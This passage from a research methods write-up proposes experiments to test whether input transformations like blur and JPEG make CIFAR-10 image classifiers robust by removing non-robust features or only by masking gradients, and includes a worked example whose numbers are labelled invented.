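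In the withheld-gradient arm, the classifier receives the attacker's image unchanged, but the attack software receives a spoiled gradient. The defended model is then the same function as the bare classifier and has the same adversarial examples, so any apparent gain in robustness must come from failed search. Sitawarin and colleagues came close to running this arm when they attacked one model with three kinds of gradient and measured very different accuracies.

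The experimenter can degrade the gradient to different degrees. Setting it to zero reproduces the effect of rounding on plain PGD. Mixing the true gradient with noise imitates BPDA, which uses an imperfect substitute for the true gradient. By varying the amount of noise, the experimenter can plot how much a worse gradient inflates measured robustness while the model's true robustness stays the same. Some runs should reuse the same noise at every step, because fresh noise partly averages out over a long attack and BPDA's errors may not.

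A blur also weakens the attacker's perturbation, whatever patterns it contains. The control therefore shrinks perturbations by the same amount but deletes random directions instead of fine detail. In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, Yin and colleagues used a low-pass filter that keeps the lowest 22% of frequency components. With this filter as the blur, a perturbation spread evenly across the spectrum keeps 22% of its squared length, or about 47% of its length. The control also keeps 22% of the dimensions, so it shrinks an evenly spread perturbation just as much. It keeps the lowest 5% of frequencies, so that the picture stays recognisable, and fills the other 17% with random mixtures of all the remaining frequencies. If attacks depend on fine patterns in particular, the blur should protect the classifier better than the control.

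Each arm needs two classifiers. The original, trained on ordinary images, shows what happens when a transformation removes patterns the classifier already uses. The second, a copy trained further on transformed images, shows whether the classifier then learns other fragile patterns. Gao and colleagues would expect this retraining to undo some of the transformation's protection. In the two arms that leave the image unchanged, the second classifier should get the same amount of further training on ordinary images, so that extra training alone can't explain a difference.

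### Measuring removal without attacking the defended model

The experiment needs a measure of feature removal that doesn't depend on whether an attack fails, because it is meant to explain that failure. The mislabelled training sets of Ilyas and colleagues provide one. A classifier trained on them learns about real photographs from the patterns in the attacker's changes. If a transformation removes those patterns, a classifier trained on the transformed set should learn much less about real photographs.

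The transformation will also make ordinary images harder to learn from, so the score compares the two losses:

R = 1 − [ (N_T − c) / (N − c) ] / [ (A_T − c) / (A − c) ]

N is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the mislabelled set, A is the accuracy of one trained on ordinary data, and the subscript T marks the same accuracies with the transformation applied. The accuracy of guessing is c, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Every classifier is tested on correctly labelled photographs, transformed in the same way as its training images. The removal score R is 0 if the transformation reduces the above-chance accuracy of both kinds of classifier by the same fraction. It is 1 if a classifier trained on the transformed mislabelled set does no better than guessing.

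The nearest precedent is *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), which studied small perturbations added to images to stop others from training models on them. Simple compression of the training images countered all 12 perturbation methods tested and restored average accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73%. So compression can stop a network from learning faint planted patterns. But those patterns were meant to spoil training, whereas the patterns in the mislabelled sets also help classify real photographs.

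The random-label and shifted-label sets are likely to err in opposite directions. With random labels, some robust features leak into the set and may survive a blur, so the score would understate how much the blur removed. With shifted labels, the visible shapes point to the wrong class. If a transformation weakens the attacker's patterns without removing them, the shapes may dominate training and push accuracy below chance, so the score would overstate removal. The two scores together give a rough range. Sets built from adversarial bugs, like those of Crawford and colleagues, provide a check on the lower end of the accuracy scale.

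Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted-label set built with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the set were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50. The removal score should therefore use the same architecture as the defended classifier, or it may measure patterns that this classifier doesn't use.

A remaining weakness is that the patterns in the mislabelled set may be weaker than the same patterns in ordinary photographs, so rounding could erase the attack's version and keep the natural one. To check, the experimenter can train a classifier on the untransformed mislabelled set and test it on transformed photographs. If it still does well, the natural patterns have survived. A poor result is ambiguous, because the classifier could fail either because the patterns are gone or because it was never trained on transformed images.

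### Measuring the smallest successful budget

Accuracy at 8/255 is a poor measure of how well each arm resists attack, because it is still zero if a transformation doubles the budget an attack needs from 1/255 to 2/255. A better measure is ε₅₀, the smallest budget at which the best available attack succeeds on half the images. To measure it, the experimenter runs several adaptive attacks on each image at a range of budgets, records the smallest budget at which any of them succeeds, and takes the median over the images.

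For scale, Crawford and colleagues' PGD results place ε₅₀ between 1 and 3 brightness levels for their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and between 8 and 16 for their adversarially trained one.

Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest change that alters data features by following the gradient of a group of separately trained classifiers and checking whether the resulting change fooled the classifier under attack. This favours changes to shared features over bugs specific to one network. Repeating this in each arm would help show whether a transformation increases the size of the change needed to alter features or only the size needed to exploit bugs. A median is safer than an average because an average has no clear value if every attack fails on some images.

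Images that the defended model mislabels without an attack should count as having a smallest budget of zero. Otherwise a transformation could appear to help by making the model mislabel the most vulnerable images before the attack begins. A second count, limited to images that every model initially labels correctly, compares attack difficulty more fairly. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a success rate near one half is about 1.6 percentage points.

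The attacks should include:

- PGD through the transformation, with exact gradients where they exist;
- BPDA with the identity function and with a trained stand-in;
- attacks restricted to low frequencies;
- transfer attacks from a slightly robust source model;
- a query attack that uses no gradients.

For random transformations, the gradient attacks should also use EOT.

The corrected evaluation of the multi-resolution defence shows the value of trying several attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) improved their attack in stages. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under 500 steps of PGD. It fell to 32.6% when they built the adversarial images on a version of the model that averaged its predictions instead of using CrossMax. Averaging the gradient over random draws lowered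 it to 27.5%, and using more steps, up to 100 draws per step and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. A second attack, which began with three times the permitted perturbation budget and gradually tightened it, reduced accuracy to 13.8%. The model classified 10.9% of images correctly under both attacks.

In every arm, the experimenter should plot ε₅₀ against the number of steps and the number of gradient samples per step, and plot the success rate against the budget. If ε₅₀ is still falling at the end of the longest run, the measured value is only an upper limit. A flat curve is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 100 samples per step, but they tested one attack on 32 images. Sitawarin and colleagues found that one attack barely improved with four times as many steps, but a better attack then broke nearly every image.

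### Comparing many transformations

A few arms can't show whether feature removal explains robustness in general. For that, the experimenter needs many transformations, such as blurs, median filters, compression, rounding, added noise and random-direction filters, each at several strengths. A regression can then test whether the removal score predicts the smallest successful budget:

log ε₅₀ = a + b·R + k·log s + g·G + error

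The shrinkage s is the fraction of a perturbation's length that remains after the transformation, divided by the same fraction for the difference between two photographs of different classes. The division is needed because a transformation that halves all contrast weakens the picture as much as the attack, and a retrained classifier can undo that change. G measures gradient quality. If attenuation alone explains the protection, b should be near 0 and k near −1, since halving a perturbation's effect doubles the perturbation budget the attacker needs. If removing non-robust features adds protection beyond attenuation, b should be positive.

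Stronger blurs remove more features and also shrink perturbations more, so a regression on blurs alone could not separate the two effects. The random-direction filters help because they can shrink a perturbation greatly without specifically targeting fine patterns. Different strengths of the same blur are not independent evidence, so the relationship should hold when the experimenter leaves out one whole family of transformations at a time.

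Gomes offers two useful measures of gradient quality. One is the cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step attack and from PGD, which is high if the first gradient points in a useful direction. The other is the average similarity between PGD's perturbations at consecutive steps. Both tracked how far accuracy fell when Gomes replaced a one-step attack with a stronger one. Gomes warns that the scores depend on the architecture, so they should be compared only between models that share one.

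The scores also depend on how robust the network is. At 8/255, the similarity between the one-step and PGD perturbations was 0.72 for an adversarially trained network, 0.066 for a network with severe gradient masking, and 0.064 for an ordinary ResNet-18. PGD fooled the ResNet-18 on every image, so a low score doesn't mean that an attack will fail. If removing fragile features makes the gradient smoother, including G in the regression could hide part of a real effect. The experimenter should run the regression with and without G, and repeat it using only transformations that have exact gradients.

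Comparing datasets provides a further test. Maiya and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers respond to attacks mostly at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on TinyImageNet. The same blur should therefore have a higher removal score on CIFAR-10. If feature removal matters, the blur should also raise ε₅₀ more there.

### Checking that the attacks work

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs of gradient masking:

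1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
3. An attack with no limit on its budget sometimes fails. Such an attacker could replace the whole picture.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

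Checking for all five warning signs takes little work compared with designing a new attack, and the withheld-gradient arm shows which of them appear when masking is certain. But they may not catch every case, according to the 2018 paper, and Gomes calls them crude. For example, one network in Gomes's tests, trained by a method called feature scattering, kept 67.5% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, about the same under a black-box attack and slightly more under a one-step attack. With no budget limit, PGD reduced accuracy to zero. The main warning sign was that doubling the budget lowered accuracy by only 6 points. AutoAttack then reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39%.

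Mistakes in the attack software can also make a defence look weaker than it is, as happened in the first evaluation of the multi-resolution defence. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished adversarial images and scoring them with a separate script. The script should compare each image with the original photograph, confirm that the change is within the budget, and run the unmodified defended model with new random draws. The files should keep full numerical precision, since rounding could erase very small changes.

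### Planting adversarial examples

A stronger check is to create a model that certainly has adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image. Applied to a defended model, the procedure is:

1. Draw random images close to the original, and others exactly at the edge of the budget.
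2. Pass them all through the transformation and the classifier, stopping just before the final layer.
3. Replace the final layer with a new one that has two outputs. Train it to give the original and the nearby images one label and the edge images the other.
4. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, run the attack on the original image.

Each edge image is now an adversarial example within the budget, so an attack that finds none has failed. Only the final layer is new, so the attack still has to work against the same transformation and almost the same network. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to succeed on at least 95% of images to pass.

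The test must be hard enough that random guessing rarely finds the planted examples, because otherwise even a poor attack will pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore give a random search about as many tries as the attack gets, and compare the two success rates. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test, in which the boundary between the labels lies very close to the planted examples, and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack passes only if it reaches that success rate in a version where random search still does much worse.

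They applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were too weak, and it flagged 11. For one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, the original attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The evaluation code allowed part of the network to change during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example and cut the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less. When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on the multi-resolution defence, its original attack passed only 60% of the time.

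One of the two evaluations that wrongly passed was for the feature-scattering defence, which had also shown few of the warning signs. Random search found more than 75% of the planted examples, so the test was too easy. In the other evaluation, the attack worked, but its users had aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it corrected the model's mistake on some misclassified images. The planted test couldn't detect this because the new two-label classifier never starts with a wrong answer. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a reliable evaluation, but not sufficient.

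If rounding maps every image within the budget to the same output, no final layer can separate the edge images from the others, so an adversarial example cannot be planted. Zimmermann and colleagues skip images for which the separation fails. This experiment should report the share of skipped images separately, because it may show that the transformation has erased the differences. A random transformation needs more care, since the final layer has to separate the two groups on most draws.

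### Proving that no harmful change exists

When attacks on a small network find no harmful change, *complete verification* can, given enough time, either find one within the budget or prove that none exists. Ordinary certification methods only calculate a lower limit on robustness, which may be far below the true value.

Many networks consist of linear operations and units that pass on a positive input unchanged (on) or output zero for a negative one (off). Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is linear, and the verifier can calculate the worst change exactly. Twenty units that an attacker could switch on or off allow about a million combinations. To avoid checking them all, the verifier calculates a limit for a group of combinations and discards the group if even the worst case leaves the label unchanged. The number of combinations still grows too quickly for large networks.

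A blur is linear, so the verifier can treat it as an extra first layer. Rounding adds more cases, because the verifier must check which thresholds each pixel can cross. Chen and colleagues did this by brute force, checking every rounded version of a handwritten digit that an attacker could produce. JPEG is harder still, because each rounded coefficient depends on 64 pixels.

The experimenter can find the exact ε₅₀ for a small network in each arm by repeating the proof at different budgets. The gap between this value and the one from the attacks measures failed search directly. If the gap is small for blur and large for JPEG, the JPEG results on bigger networks deserve less trust. A small gap on a small network is weaker evidence about a large one, because the large network's gradients may behave differently.

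### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main reason a transformation appears to work. "Disrupted bugs" means the transformation interferes with quirks of one network and leaves predictive patterns alone. A dash means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Explanation | Removal score | ε₅₀ under the best attack | Longer or better search | Blur compared with random-direction control | Planted examples | Complete verification |
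|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | High | Rises with removal score | Little change | Blur protects more | Attack finds them | Confirms the rise |
| Attenuation | Low | Rises as perturbations shrink | Little change | Equal protection | Attack finds them | Confirms the rise |
| Missing, wrong or noisy gradients | – | Too high until gradients improve | ε₅₀ falls with better gradients or more draws | – | Attack misses many | Finds changes the attack missed |
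| Mismatch | – | No rise | ε₅₀ falls once the attack includes the transformation | – | Unaware attack misses many | Finds changes the unaware attack missed |
| Too little search | – | Too high until search is adequate | ε₅₀ falls with more steps | – | Attack misses many | Finds changes the attack missed |
| Counting | – | No rise if clean errors count as zero | Little change | – | Attack finds them | No rise over all images |
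| Disrupted bugs | Low | Small rise | Little change | – | Attack finds them | Confirms a small rise |

Several explanations can apply to the same transformation. JPEG compression might remove some features, weaken others and block the gradient, so its results would combine several rows.

### A worked example with invented results

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on ordinary data scores 95% without a blur and 90% with it, while one trained on the random-label set scores 63% without the blur and 26% with it. Chance accuracy is 10%, so blurring leaves 80/85, or 94%, of the above-chance accuracy for ordinary data and 16/53, or 30%, for the random-label set. The removal score is 1 − 0.30/0.94 = 0.68.

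The next table gives invented results for the original classifier, before any retraining. Budgets are in brightness levels, and the results cover only images that all the models label correctly without an attack.

| Arm | Removal score | ε₅₀, plain PGD | ε₅₀, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Blur | 0.68 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Unchanged image, gradient withheld | 0 | above 16 | 1.7 |
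| JPEG | 0.52 | above 16 | 3.4 |
| Random-direction control | 0.28 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

In the withheld-gradient arm, plain PGD received a gradient of zero, and the best attack received a noisy gradient about as good as the one BPDA provides for JPEG. The model is unchanged, so its true ε₅₀ is 1.5, and the noisy gradient made the best attack overestimate it by about 13%. If BPDA causes a similar error for JPEG, JPEG's true ε₅₀ is about 3.0. Nearly all of JPEG's apparent robustness to plain PGD came from failed search, but some real protection remains.

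The blur and the control both shrink perturbations to 47% of their length, and shrinkage alone would raise ε₅₀ from 1.5 to about 3.2. The control's ε₅₀ is close to this figure, and the blur's is more than a full level above it. Just under half of the blur's gain therefore depends on which patterns it deletes. This supports feature removal as a partial explanation. At the usual budget of 8/255, most attacks would still succeed in every arm, so the blur would be useless as a defence.

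Suppose retraining lowers ε₅₀ to 2.4 for the blur and 2.5 for the control. The blur still removes the same patterns, but its advantage has disappeared. To find out why, the experimenter attacks the retrained classifier through the blur and builds a new mislabelled set from the results. A new classifier trained on this set, with the blur in place, scores 48% on real photographs. The attacks must therefore be using predictive patterns that survive the blur, and the retrained classifier evidently now relies on them.

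Finally, suppose the regression covers 60 transformations. For original classifiers, a 0.1 increase in the removal score is associated with a 5% higher ε₅₀ (95% confidence interval 2% to 8%). For retrained classifiers, the estimate is zero (95% confidence interval −3% to 3%). In this hypothetical case, removing non-robust features makes an existing classifier somewhat harder to attack, but the benefit disappears if the classifier can adapt to the transformation.

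### Results that would refute the claim or leave it undecided

The feature-removal claim would fail for a transformation if both removal scores were close to 1 and attacks still succeeded at budgets no larger than those for the random-direction control. This result wouldn't depend on gradient quality, because a successful attack proves that a harmful change exists. Crawford and colleagues' measure of feature use could then help explain the failure. If the successful changes mostly exploit bugs, attacks don't need non-robust features. If the changes alter predictive patterns, the transformation has missed some or the classifier has learned new ones.

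The claim would fail as a general account of why transformations work if the removal score didn't predict ε₅₀ across families of transformations and the confidence interval was narrow enough to exclude a useful effect. It would also be in doubt if, after accounting for shrinkage, transformations with low removal scores protected as well as those with high scores.

A high ε₅₀ would leave the claim undecided if the best attack missed planted examples, if ε₅₀ was still falling at the end of the longest run, or if a black-box attack did better than the white-box ones. It would also leave the claim undecided if the random-label and shifted-label scores disagreed widely, or if removal and shrinkage rose together so closely that the regression couldn't separate them. Any image whose verification ran out of time would be undecided too. If a transformation reduced clean accuracy almost to chance,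 the removal score would be the ratio of two very small numbers, and neither a high score nor a failed attack would mean much.
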